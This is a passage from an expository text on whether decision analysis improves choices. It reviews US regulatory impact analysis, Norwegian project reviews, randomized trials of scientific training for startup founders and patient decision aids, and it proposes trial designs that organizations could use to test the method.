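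Norway reviews the choice of project separately from its budget. Since 2005, consultants have also reviewed large projects early, while the government is still comparing options such as a bridge, a tunnel or doing nothing. An error in the estimate can do the most harm at this stage. Welde and Odeck reported in 2017 that the estimated costs of Norwegian road projects had risen sharply during early planning, before parliament set the budgets against which the scheme's good record is measured. By then the government had usually settled on the road, so an accurate P85 came too late to affect the choice.

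## Whether regulatory impact analysis improves regulation

Governments also apply formal analysis to regulations, through regulatory impact analysis (RIA). An RIA can improve regulation only if the analysis is sound, it changes the rule, and the changed rule is better than the one the agency would otherwise have issued. There is less evidence on each of these conditions than on the one before it.

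### What an RIA contains and who reviews it

In 1981 President Reagan ordered US executive agencies to prepare a benefit-cost analysis for every major new regulation. All his successors up to 2008 kept the practice (Hahn and Tetlock, *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, 2008). President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with one that remains in force. Its strictest requirements apply mainly to rules that affect the economy by at least $100m a year. President Biden raised that threshold to $200m in 2023, but OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) uses $100m again.

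*Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable* (Ellig 2016) describes the four parts of a thorough regulatory impact analysis. The agency first has to show that a problem exists and what causes it. Citing the law that requires it to regulate is not enough. It then lists alternatives, such as a stricter or weaker rule, a later deadline, or leaving the matter to the states. Finally, it estimates the benefits and the costs. The costs include everything society gives up, not just what companies spend to comply. If a rule's effects reach $1bn a year, the agency must also formally analyse the uncertainty in its estimates.

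Analysts put a price on safety using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10m for a change that prevents one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10m. A rule that prevents 50 deaths a year would then have annual benefits of $500m, and if it costs $300m a year, its net benefit is $200m a year.

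The agency sends its proposal and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which is part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2006 OMB reviewed 600 rules and spent an average of 56 days on each. It accepted 69 percent with changes and 27 percent without changes, and agencies withdrew or had wrongly submitted the rest. Changes can be only to a rule's wording, so the 69 percent doesn't measure how much the economics mattered.

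### Leaded gasoline

The best-known success is the American rule that phased lead out of gasoline. When the Reagan administration took office, it planned to eliminate the rule. An initial analysis found that the benefits of removing lead exceeded the costs by so much that officials quickly organized a more detailed one.

According to Hahn and Tetlock, that second analysis valued the reduction in adults' blood pressure at more than $18bn, counting medical costs, lost wages and deaths. It added almost $2bn for children who would no longer need medical treatment or remedial education, about $3bn for savings on car maintenance, and $600m for avoiding pollution from drivers who put leaded fuel in cars built for unleaded. A model of the refining industry estimated the total cost at less than $2bn. Even if the blood pressure estimate had been completely wrong, the other benefits would have exceeded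 the cost by more than $3bn. The model also showed that refiners would save another $200m if they could bank credits for cutting lead early.

The government adopted a stricter limit than the one it had meant to abolish, along with a market in lead permits. As with the British manufacturer whose board had refused a safer design, the earlier position is on record, so it is clearer than usual what would have happened without the analysis. But the claim that the analysis "persuaded everyone" comes from Christopher DeMuth, the OMB official in charge of reviewing the rule. People cite the case because it went so well, so it can't show how often an RIA has such an effect.

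### How good the analyses are

Most RIAs fall well short of the lead analysis. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley used a 76-item checklist to examine 74 American analyses of environmental rules from three administrations. They found that 69 percent gave no quantitative information on net benefits, which an official would need to compare versions of a rule. Andrea Renda applied a similar checklist to all 70 impact assessments that the European Commission had completed by June 2005.

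| Estimate included in the analysis | 74 US analyses | 70 European analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of total costs | 65% | 19% |
| Range of total costs | 34% | 13% |
| Best estimate of total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| Range of total benefits | 26% | 3% |
| Best estimate of net benefits | 12% | 13% |
| Range of net benefits | 20% | 4% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because the scorers, standards and periods differed. An analysis also earns checklist credit for including a number, even if the number is wrong.

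Agencies can reasonably say that some benefits are impossible to price, but some of the gaps in their analyses are figures they could have calculated. Of 60 American analyses that put a money value on some of a rule's costs and considered at least one alternative, 11 gave no costs for the alternatives, even though the agency had already built a cost model for the industry. Two others counted the lives a rule would save but did not multiply that number by the value of a statistical life.

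The analyses did not improve with practice either. American analyses up to 1990 included an average of 30.0 of the 76 items, and later ones included 30.5. In Europe, almost every item became less common over the three years that Renda studied.

### Whether the analysis changes the rule

The economist Richard Morgenstern collected accounts of 12 environmental rules from economists who had worked on them at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). All of them said that the analysis had improved the rule. They identified lower costs in all 12 cases and higher benefits in five. Like those from Kodak, these are the analysts' own estimates of their value, and the 12 rules were not a random sample. Some of the economists also said that the analysis helped to settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but seldom led the agency to consider a different solution.

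Williams (2008), in *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, gives a less favorable account, based on interviews with senior economists at seven agencies and departments. He asked them to rate the influence of economic analysis on their organization's rules from 1 to 10. Their ratings ranged from 2 to 10 and averaged a little over 5. When asked how much influence it should have, they gave an average of about 7.5. Several said it was difficult to bring new ideas into their agency. Williams, who spent more than 25 years in a similar job, adds that many decision-makers see the analysis only as a way to get a rule through OMB. An analysis written for that purpose comes too late to affect the choice.

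Scott Farrow ran one of the few statistical tests of regulatory review's influence. He examined 69 proposed regulations from 1967 to 1991 to see whether reviewers tended to reject those that cost more per life saved. Review had at best a slight effect. Rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than accepted ones, final rules were no better than proposed ones, and the cost per life saved did not fall over time.

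This is better evidence than the interviews because Farrow did not rely on people's opinions of their own work. But cost per life saved can rise when a rule improves. Suppose a rule would save 100 lives a year for $200m, and the agency tightens it because of the analysis, so that it saves 150 lives for $500m. The cost per life saved rises from $2m to $3.3m, but if each life saved is valued at $10m, the net benefit also rises, from $800m to $1bn. A reviewer who made rules stricter in this way, as happened with lead, would look like a failure in Farrow's data.

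The sample is also small for such variable data. In a separate set of 79 rules, the cost per life saved ranged from $100,000 for childproof cigarette lighters to $100bn for a rule on solid waste. If about two-thirds of rules lie within a factor of 15 of the median, a researcher who split 69 rules into two equal groups could reliably detect only about a sixfold difference in cost per life saved. Farrow's result rules out a dramatic effect of review, but he could easily have missed a typical cut of a third in the cost of saving a life.

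### Checking the predictions afterwards

An RIA that changes a rule may make it worse if its estimates are wrong. Winston Harrington, Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared estimates made before and after 28 rules took effect. They concluded that agencies often overestimated costs, and suggested that agencies overestimated benefits too. In 2005, OMB made a similar comparison for 47 rules and found that agencies were much more likely to overestimate benefits than to underestimate them, and slightly more likely to overestimate costs. The estimated ratio of benefits to costs therefore tended to be too high.

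Some estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde in workplaces, the safety regulator overestimated the benefits at least tenfold and the costs twofold, which made the ratio of benefits to costs at least five times too high. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, EPA estimated the benefits correctly but put the costs 20 times too high, so the actual ratio was 20 times the estimate.

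The optimizer's curse explains why agencies overestimate benefits, but not why they overestimate costs. If agencies tend to issue the rules with the highest estimated net benefits, the estimates for those rules will overstate benefits and understate costs. Agencies may overestimate costs because companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to, or because companies exaggerate the expense beforehand to discourage the regulator.

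Neither set of rules was a random sample, because researchers can check only rules that someone has collected data on, and few agencies want to pay for data collection. Academics may also prefer rules that are likely to yield a publishable result. Harrington later showed that small changes to OMB's sample could drastically change its conclusion.

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, but the data were not good enough. He and his colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute, instead chose nine studies, mostly through competitions, that made 34 comparisons across 24 regulations. The studies again suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Many of them used a comparison group. For a rule meant to keep one type of salmonella out of eggs, Randall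 Lutter compared illnesses from that type with those from other types that are common in poultry but not in eggs, and could not rule out that the rule had no effect. EPA underestimated costs for a rule on renewable fuels, where the price of credits exceeded its estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013, partly because the agency had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels.

Several of the errors occurred because agencies used old information about what companies were already doing. If an agency expects 100 factories to install a filter, but 30 have already done so, it will overestimate both the costs and the benefits by 43 percent. The ratio between them will still be right, and so will the decision to issue the rule, which is one reason inaccurate estimates don't always lead to bad choices.

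### Whether the changed rules are better

RIAs do not appear to reliably stop rules whose costs exceed their benefits. Hahn and Tetlock examined 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put money values on substantial benefits and costs. By the agencies' own figures, 14 were likely to fail a benefit-cost test, and their costs exceeded their benefits by about $2.8bn a year. Some of the 14 may have had benefits that nobody priced, and Congress sometimes requires a rule whatever it costs. None of the economists Williams interviewed thought a benefit-cost calculation should dictate the decision.

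The wide range in cost per life saved suggests that regulators could save more lives for the same money. If the government moved $100m from a rule that costs $100m per life to one that costs $1m per life, it would save 99 more people. The range was wider in the 19 years after 1986 than in the 19 years before, although decades of review should have narrowed it.

John Graham and two colleagues offered more favourable evidence in 2006. The average ratio of benefits to costs for major rules had risen from about 5 to about 13 under President George W. Bush, and they took this as a sign that analysis had improved. Hahn and Tetlock were not convinced, because the ratio leaves out rules whose benefits nobody had given a monetary value, and these rules added more than $3bn in costs in 2003 and 2004 alone. Judging an administration by the ratio also gives it credit for its predecessor's work. One of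 the best rules of the period, on diesel engines, had benefits about 25 times its costs, but it stemmed from air quality standards that the Clinton administration had issued in 1997.

### The case for keeping a practice with no proven effect

Hahn and Tetlock concluded that there was no evidence that regulatory analysis had a significant general impact, and only anecdotes to suggest it had made any difference. Williams called this premature, because outsiders cannot see the drafts and arguments inside an agency, where analysis may have most of its effect. He is right that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of effect, but if outsiders cannot see the effect, they also have no reason to believe it is large.

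Hahn and Tetlock nevertheless wanted more benefit-cost analysis, partly for a reason close to Williams's point that effects on policy are hard to measure. They also argued that the prospect of review deters agencies from proposing bad rules. This benefit could be large and still not show up in a study like Farrow's. Suppose agencies would propose 100 rules without review, 30 of them bad, and that they drop 20 of the bad ones because they expect OMB to object. A researcher will see only 80 proposals. If OMB approves them all, review will seem to have had no effect, although it prevented 20 of the 30 bad rules.

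Requiring analysis could also deter good rules, and that effect would be just as invisible. An agency may drop a good rule because its benefits are hard to price, as with protection against terrorism or financial crises. To find out whether the requirement deters more good rules or bad ones, researchers would need to see what agencies do when it changes. In one such case, Congress relaxed the benefit-cost requirements on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission stopped doing the analyses because it thought it could then issue rules faster. This is evidence that the requirement had been a burden, but not that it had kept out bad rules.

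Hahn and Tetlock also argued that analysis costs little compared with what is at stake. An average RIA cost about $700,000 and OMB's review about $20,000, so analyzing and reviewing 100 major rules a year cost $72m. If analysis adds $72m to the net benefits of one of those rules, it pays for all of them. They also calculated that stopping the 14 failing rules would have saved more than $250m a year. Those rules had already been through the review process, so this is a saving that better review could have achieved.

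The $72m also excludes the cost of delay, which Hahn and Tetlock agree a full calculation should include. If a rule would bring net benefits of $500m a year, a 56-day delay loses $77m of them, which is more than a year of analyses costs. Delay loses nothing if the agency has other work to finish in the meantime, and delaying a bad rule is a gain. Still, the argument that analysis is worthwhile because it is cheap holds only if review seldom delays good rules for long.

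### What happens in court

Since 2008 researchers have begun using court rulings to test whether the quality of an analysis has consequences. Companies and campaigners often challenge rules in court, and judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored something important. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) examined 126 major US regulations proposed between 2008 and 2013. Trained evaluators had scored each regulation's analysis from 0 to 20, and the average was 10.7. Courts later overturned 23 of the rules at least in part.

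Across all 126 rules, the quality of the analysis had no significant relationship with whether a rule survived in court. For the 53 rules where the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decision, each extra point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of being overturned. For the other 73, quality made no detectable difference. A plausible reason is that judges examine an analysis closely only when the agency relies on it.

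The finding is fragile because the main regression has 25 explanatory variables and only 23 overturned rules, and the key result is barely significant at the 5 percent level. Carrigan and colleagues got similar results without the control variables, which is reassuring. But a rule that survives in court is not necessarily a good one. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors, and an agency can do that and still choose an option whose costs exceed its benefits.

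The study also provides evidence about whether analysis influences rules. For 58 percent of these rules, agencies gave no real explanation of how they had used the analysis. If Hahn and Tetlock's average still held, analysing each rule had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Some agencies may have used the analysis without saying so, since explaining how they used a very poor analysis made defeat more likely.

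Ellig studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an American financial markets regulator that courts had forced to change how it made rules. Between 2005 and 2011 a federal appeals court rejected three SEC rules, partly because of their economic analysis. The last rule would have made companies include board candidates nominated by shareholders in the election materials they send to investors. The court found, among other faults, that the SEC had not estimated what this would cost companies, although it had the evidence to do so. In 2012 the SEC issued new guidance that brought economists into rulemaking from the start. The number of financial economists with doctorates at the SEC rose from 30 in 2011 to 73 in 2015.

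Ellig compared seven SEC rules from before the guidance with seven from after it. The average score rose from 4.4 to 8.3 out of 20, close to the 10.7 average for executive branch agencies. The SEC also explained much more often how it had used the analysis. In its 2014 reform of money market funds, for instance, its economists showed why investors rush to withdraw in a crisis. The SEC then let the share price float for the institutional funds most exposed to such runs, and exempted funds that hold government debt. But it still hardly ever calculated net benefits for the alternatives, and its score for explaining how net benefits had affected its choice went from 0.1 to 0.3 out of 5.

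With only seven rules on each side, differences in subject could account for some of the improvement. One person, who had helped create the scoring system, also graded all 14 rules. The rise is still large, and the defeats surprised the SEC, so the agency was probably not about to improve anyway. Courts can probably make an agency analyse its rules better, but critics fear that courts also make agencies invent figures. Two of these critics, Jeff Schwartz and Alexandrea Nelson, argue that the SEC greatly overstated the cost of a rule on minerals from conflict zones because it felt obliged to produce a number.

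### Who decides what counts

Agencies follow OMB's guidance, Circular A-4, on what to count and how. A government can change the result of an analysis by revising the guidance, even if the evidence stays the same. In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a new version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new version set the default discount rate at 2 percent, recommended counting effects outside the United States, and kept a recommendation that agencies could give more weight to effects on poorer people.

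The previous version, from 2003, used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. A benefit of $1bn in 50 years is worth $372m today at 2 percent, $228m at 3 percent and only $34m at 7 percent. A climate rule that costs $100m now to produce that benefit passes easily at 2 or 3 percent and fails at 7 percent.

There were scholarly as well as political reasons for the 2023 revision of Circular A-4. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, thought that new research justified a revision, though he had some reservations. The revision did not last. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that President Trump revoked the order that had started it and told OMB to bring back the 2003 version.

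Weighting by income matters most for rules that move money from one group to another. In a standard benefit-cost analysis, a $1bn payment from taxpayers to poor families has a cost of $1bn and a benefit of $1bn, so its net benefit is zero. If each dollar is given twice as much weight when it goes to the families, the payment has a net benefit of $1bn. Both results depend on a choice of weights as well as on data. According to Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the analysis OIRA requires gives no useful guidance for many tax and transfer rules and that the White House should exempt them.

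EPA made a larger change in January 2026. It is ending its longstanding practice of calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). In the decade to 2006, EPA's air pollution rules accounted for about half of both the costs and the benefits of the major federal regulations that OMB counted.

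Leaving health benefits out of an impact analysis can reverse its conclusion. Suppose a limit on soot costs industry $1bn a year, prevents 300 deaths and brings $200m of other benefits. If each prevented death is valued at $10m, the net benefit is $2.2bn a year. If health is left out, the limit appears to lose $800m a year, and an agency that repealed it could report a gain of that amount. Estimates of health benefits are uncertain, but the usual remedy is to give a range, as OMB did when it put the yearly benefits of major rules in that decade at $99bn to $484bn. Leaving the benefit out treats it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

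Outside researchers can still do the calculation, though they cannot make the agency use their figure. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will do about $780bn of damage through dirtier air, on top of the lost climate benefits. A published RIA makes this kind of challenge easier because critics can see which assumption drives the result.

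While EPA was dropping these values, the White House was extending OIRA review to independent agencies such as the SEC, which had never had to submit their rules. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how they should begin. Counting the agencies under review would therefore show an increase in the use of benefit-cost analysis, even though EPA, the agency with the largest estimated benefits, stopped putting dollar values on most of them in the same period.

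## Experiments and other designs that isolate the effect of a decision method

Governments usually change their rules on regulatory analysis along with many other policies, so researchers struggle to isolate the effect of the analysis. Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss determines who uses a method, users and non-users will on average be similar in size, wealth and skill, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the method.

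Macmillan called such an experiment "impossible" for oil companies, because none would agree to go without the techniques while its rivals used them. She is probably right about whole companies, but a trial can instead randomize people or individual decisions, last a few months, and offer both groups something useful.

### Four trials with startup founders

An experiment close to Macmillan's began in Milan in 2016. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, gave ten training sessions to the founders of 116 Italian startups and taught a randomly chosen group of them to reason like scientists. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

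Both groups learned the same tools, such as customer surveys and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of how a company makes money. The control group could use the tools as they liked, while the instructors asked the other founders to state a theory of why customers would buy, derive predictions from it, test them, and revise their beliefs. One London founder who sold consumer electronics theorized that customers don't care about technology and only want their problem solved. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

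Each instructor taught both groups, at different times so that the groups would not meet. Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine in London. Both groups therefore had the same teacher, hours and tools. This matters because a company that tries decision analysis also gets extra meetings and outside attention, which might help regardless of the method. However, the instructors knew which group they were teaching, so their enthusiasm could have affected the results.

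| Trial | Firms | Effect on share that closed | Effect on revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points* | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254* |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points* | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points* | +€6,999* |

(An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 5 percent level.)

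The scientific training most clearly affected whether and when founders abandoned their projects. About a third of all founders did so during the study. The rate was 9.8 percentage points higher among those with the training, and they abandoned their projects about 2.7 weeks earlier. The trials had about 380 firms per group, slightly more than the roughly 370 needed, by the usual formula, to reliably detect a difference of that size.

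### Whether closing more startups is an improvement

Camuffo and colleagues count closing as a good result because it saves founders from wasting time and money on a bad idea. The trials can't confirm this directly because a closed startup has no later results. In the researchers' model, a founder commits to an idea when her probability of success exceeds some threshold, and the training raises the threshold by making her more aware of what could go wrong. A higher threshold leads founders to drop some good ideas along with the bad ones.

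Another explanation, from a trial summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, is that trained founders closed more often because they predicted the value of their business within a narrower range. Suppose two founders can each pay £10,000 for a market test before deciding whether to invest £50,000. One thinks the business has an even chance of being worth nothing or £80,000. She should buy the test because it gives her an even chance of going on to gain £30,000, which is worth £15,000 on average. The other founder thinks the business will be worth either £30,000 or £50,000. He also expects £40,000 on average, but neither result would give him a profit, so he should close at once.

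His decision is right only if the narrow range is accurate, but people's ranges are usually too narrow. Revenue is the best check, because trained founders should have earned less as a group if the training led them to abandon good businesses. They earned more on average, even with the closed startups included. This suggests that the training did not make founders drop many businesses that were about to earn money, though most startups earn little in their first year anyway.

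The revenue gain is much less certain than its p-value of 0.03 implies. Revenue varied so widely between firms, with a standard deviation of about €83,000, that chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups of 380 firms by about €6,000. Camuffo and colleagues got a smaller margin of error largely because they grouped firms by instructor when calculating it, which can understate uncertainty when there are few such groups. One firm's revenue grew by almost €1.5m. If that firm was in the trained group, it raised the group's average by €3,900, more than half of the reported gain. Reliably detecting a gain of €7,000 would take about 2,200 firms per group.

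The results on changing course are even less settled. In the first trial, the training made founders more likely to radically change their product or target customers, but it did not in the later trials. Across all four trials, trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues see this as a sign of more focused search. They found this pattern after their original result did not recur, so it needs to be confirmed with new data.

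### How close the training is to decision analysis

Decision analysis and scientific training for founders rest on a similar view of uncertainty. Camuffo and colleagues model a founder's beliefs as subjective probabilities that she updates with evidence, and they treat testing a theory as spending resources to get information. But these probabilities are part of the researchers' model of the founders, and the course itself taught theories and tests, not payoffs, decision trees or expected monetary values.

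The trials are therefore good evidence for two steps of decision analysis, framing a problem clearly and gathering information that could change the decision. Many analysts think those steps matter most. The trials don't show that calculating and comparing the values of the options adds anything.

A founder also usually makes her own decisions, while an analyst in a large company has to persuade managers who may have their own reasons to prefer another option. The same training could therefore change fewer decisions in a large company. The London trial is the closest of the four to that setting because it included more established small firms, and its effect on closing was about average.

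### Decision aids for patients

Medical researchers have run far more trials of ways to help people make decisions. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out the options, gives the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. Like a decision analysis, it covers options, uncertainties and values, but it need not include any calculation.

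*Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a 2024 Cochrane review, combined 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 adults. The trials compared decision aids with usual care for 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement.

| Outcome | Effect of the aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | +11.9 points | 107 | High |
| Patients with an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many | 25 | High |
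| Patients whose choice fits their informed values | 1.75 times as many | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

Decision aids have large and well-established effects on patients' knowledge. Whether patients choose the treatment that fits their informed values comes closer to measuring decision quality. If 40 percent would do so without an aid, 70 percent would with one. But only a tenth of the trials measured this outcome, so Cochrane has only moderate confidence in the result. Part of the improvement may also be the gain in knowledge counted again, since the measure requires the patient's values to be informed.

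None of the trials measured whether patients got the health outcomes they had said they wanted, according to *Helping patients make informed healthcare decisions*, NZ Doctor's summary of the review.

This gap matters less in medicine than in a company. When two treatments work about equally well, a patient who understands them and picks the one with the side effects she minds least has decided well, whatever happens next. A company mostly wants results such as profit. If its managers know more and choose in line with their stated aims, the method is weakly effective in Clemen's sense, but the company still doesn't know whether it earns more as a result.

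The lack of any effect on regret is harder to interpret because people judge decisions partly by their outcomes. A patient who chose well and then had complications may still regret the choice.

One trial did include the calculation. Researchers in England and Scotland randomly assigned 742 women with a previous caesarean to three groups, according to NEJM Clinician. The first received usual care. The second also used a computer program that gave the probability of each outcome for mother and baby under a planned vaginal birth or another caesarean. The third used a decision analysis program in which they also rated the utility of each outcome.

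*Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean* (2007) reports that 37 percent of the decision analysis group had a vaginal birth, compared with 30 percent of the usual care group. The rate in the information group was similar to that with usual care. This is weak evidence that weighing the outcomes changed choices when information alone did not, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.94 to 2.14, includes 1, or no effect. The startup trials lack this comparison with information alone. Reliably detecting a rise from 30 to 37 percent takes about 710 women per group, and the trial had about 250 per group. A higher rate of vaginal births is an improvement only if more of the women got the birth they preferred.

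### Courses in decision-making

A company can teach the method to its managers instead of hiring analysts. Siebert, Kunz and Rolf (2021), in *Effects of decision training on individuals’ decision-making proactivity*, note that experts agree on the value of such training but few studies have tested whether it works. Their field study compared people's answers at different times and did not use random assignment. Rolf concludes in *Essays on Proactive Decision-Making*, the thesis that includes the study, that courses can help people get better at identifying their objectives, thinking of alternatives, searching for information and noticing decisions before they become urgent.

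The scale behind this conclusion also covers two personality traits, taking the initiative and striving for improvement. Siebert reports in *Research Concept* that participants' skills improved significantly after an online course, while these traits stayed the same. This is mild evidence that participants didn't simply feel better about themselves after the course, since that would probably have raised all their scores. But people who have just learned that good decision-makers list their objectives also know the expected answer to a question about listing objectives. Neither study shows whether the participants' later decisions turned out better.

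A simulated company gives a more objective measure. In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (2015), 68 graduate business students each managed a computer-simulated chocolate producer. Training improved performance, especially among students less inclined to reflect on their decisions. A simulation compresses years of results into a short session and gives every participant the same market, which removes much of the luck. But participants succeed by understanding the designers' model, and a real market may reward different choices.

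### Designs an organization could use

These trials suggest several ways for an organization to test decision analysis on its own choices without permanently denying it to anyone.

The simplest is to offer an analyst's help at random. Suppose a company offers an analyst to a random half of its projects. Managers accept for 70 percent of those projects, and managers of 20 percent of the others find an analyst anyway. The projects with the offer return 9 percent on average and the rest 8 percent. The estimated effect of the analysis is then

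effect = difference in results / difference in use = (9 − 8) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 2 percentage points

This estimate applies to the projects that used an analyst only because of the offer. Directly comparing projects that used an analyst with those that didn't would be misleading, because managers may ask for help mainly with their hardest projects. Camuffo and colleagues used the same method. Their training raised founders' average score for scientific reasoning by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 5, and they estimated that a full point would raise the chance of closing by 28 percentage points. The method assumes that the offer affects results only through the analysis, which would be false if managers prepared better proposals just because an analyst might look at them. The method also needs a large sample. If the offer raises the share of projects that use an analyst by only 50 percentage points,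 the company needs four times as many projects as it would if everyone complied.

A company that has already decided to introduce decision analysis everywhere can do so one division at a time, in random order, with the divisions still waiting serving as the control group. This staggered rollout improves on Haka and colleagues' comparison of companies that changed their methods, because those companies chose when to change and may have done so when they were in trouble. The design is weaker when a company has few divisions, as most do. If three out of six go first, there are only 20 ways to choose them, so the early three would all outperform the other three by chance one time in 20. Results must also arrive before the last division starts, so the design can work for decisions about pricing or advertising but not about oil fields.

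Some organizations require analysis only for projects above a certain size, as Norway does for state projects. This lets researchers compare projects just above the threshold with projects just below it, which should be much alike except for the review. They can do this years later without asking anyone's permission. They first need to check whether managers shrink or split projects to avoid review. If a company reviews projects above £10m, and 40 projects cost between £9m and £10m but only 12 cost between £10m and £11m, managers have probably been doing so, and the two groups are no longer alike. Researchers also can't learn from this comparison how analysis affects much larger projects, where it may matter most.

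Two teams can also work on the same case, one with the method and one without. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty between cases that make company records so hard to interpret. If the correlation between the two teams' scores on the same case is *r*, then

pairs needed = (1 − r) × cases needed per group without pairing

If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, a comparison that would otherwise need 63 cases per group needs only 13 pairs. The company should assign the teams at random and have them swap roles from case to case, so that one talented team doesn't make the method look good. Because the company can carry out only one recommendation per case, either independent experts who don't know which team used the method have to score the recommendations, or the teams have to work on old cases whose results they don't know.

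The easiest step is to log what managers intend to do before they see the analysis. Most estimates of the method's value are weak because they rely on a guess about what managers would have done without it, and the log replaces that guess. If managers dropped their original choice in 8 of 100 cases, the analysis can have improved at most those 8 choices. Managers should seal their entries before the analyst begins, since otherwise they may record whatever makes them look right later. Writing down a choice and its reasons may also improve the choice, and the analysis would then appear to contribute less than it would in a company that keeps no log. A log alone can't show whether the new choices were better, but it makes a much more efficient trial possible.

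### Randomizing only the disagreements

When managers and the method agree, the company does the same thing with or without the analysis. Including these cases in a trial adds random variation to the results but no information about which choice is better. The trial can therefore leave them out:

1. Managers record the option they intend to choose.
2. An analyst who has not seen the record recommends an option.
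3. A third person compares the two.
4. If they agree, the company goes ahead as usual.
5. If they differ, a coin toss decides which option the company carries out.
6. Evaluators later compare the results of the two groups of disputed cases.

Let *q* be the share of choices that the method changes and *d* the average improvement in those choices, measured in standard deviations of the results. Over all cases, the average improvement is only *q* × *d*. For the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance, the numbers needed in each group are

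all cases: n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / (qd)²

disagreements only: n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If the method changes 10 percent of choices and improves those by 0.5 standard deviations, the average improvement over all cases is 0.05 standard deviations. A trial of all cases then needs about 6,270 cases per group, compared with about 63 for a trial of only the cases where the method changes the choice.

The hundredfold reduction overstates the savings, because the company must first analyse cases to find the disagreements. At a rate of 10 percent, finding 126 disagreements means analysing about 1,260 cases. The trial of all cases needs 12,540, half of them analysed, so the disagreement trial takes a tenth of the cases and a fifth of the analyses. A foundation that handles 1,000 grant applications a year could run it, as could a group of companies that pool their decisions, but a company that builds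 one factory every few years could not.

The figure of 63 also depends on how much the choice matters when managers and the method disagree. They will often disagree because two options are nearly equal, in which case either choice would turn out about as well. If the improvement is 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.5, the trial needs about 250 disagreements per group. It needs even more if a few huge successes dominate the results, as with the startups' revenue.

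Managers may refuse to let a coin toss decide whether their choice stands. The company could let them withdraw cases they feel strongly about before the toss, though the trial's result would then apply only to the remaining cases. Alternatively, it could randomize whether managers see the recommendation and let them make the decision. This is closer to how companies normally use analysis, but some managers will ignore the recommendation. If 60 percent of those who see it switch to it, and their choices improve as much as the other managers' choices would have if they had switched, the average improvement falls to 0.3 standard deviations and the trial needs about 174 cases of disagreement per group.

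Both versions measure only the benefit of choosing differently. If the analysis also helps people agree on a plan or carry it out well, the company will miss that benefit by leaving out the cases where the choice stays the same.

### Following up what was not funded

Many disagreements will be about whether to fund a project at all, and a rejected project produces no results of its own. Leaving such projects out of the data would bias the comparison. Suppose that in half the disagreements, managers want a project that the method rejects, and these projects would lose an average of £1m each if funded. In the other half, the method favours a project that managers reject, and these would gain an average of £1m each. If unfunded projects count as zero, following the method gains £0.5m per case and following the managers loses £0.5m, a difference of £1m. If evaluators count only funded projects,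 the difference appears to be £2m.

Zero is the right value for a rejected project only if the company leaves the money idle and loses nothing by doing so. Suppose managers want a £1m project that would return £1.2m, but the company follows the method, rejects the project and spends the money on the next one on its list, which returns £1.3m. Following the method then earns £0.1m more. An evaluator who looked only at the disputed project would see a £0.2m profit from following the managers and nothing from following the method. Evaluators therefore have to record where the money went in every case and compare the returns on the whole budget.

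The evaluators also have to find out what happened to the rejected projects. A drug company may sell a rejected drug to a competitor, and the price is part of the return on rejecting it. A scientist rejected by a foundation may do the same work with another funder's money, in which case the foundation's grant would have added less than it seemed to. Rejected applicants have little reason to answer questionnaires, and those who did well elsewhere may be the most willing to reply. Public records such as patents, company accounts and trial registers avoid much of this problem. The evaluators should fix the measures and dates before the first coin toss and apply them equally to both groups.

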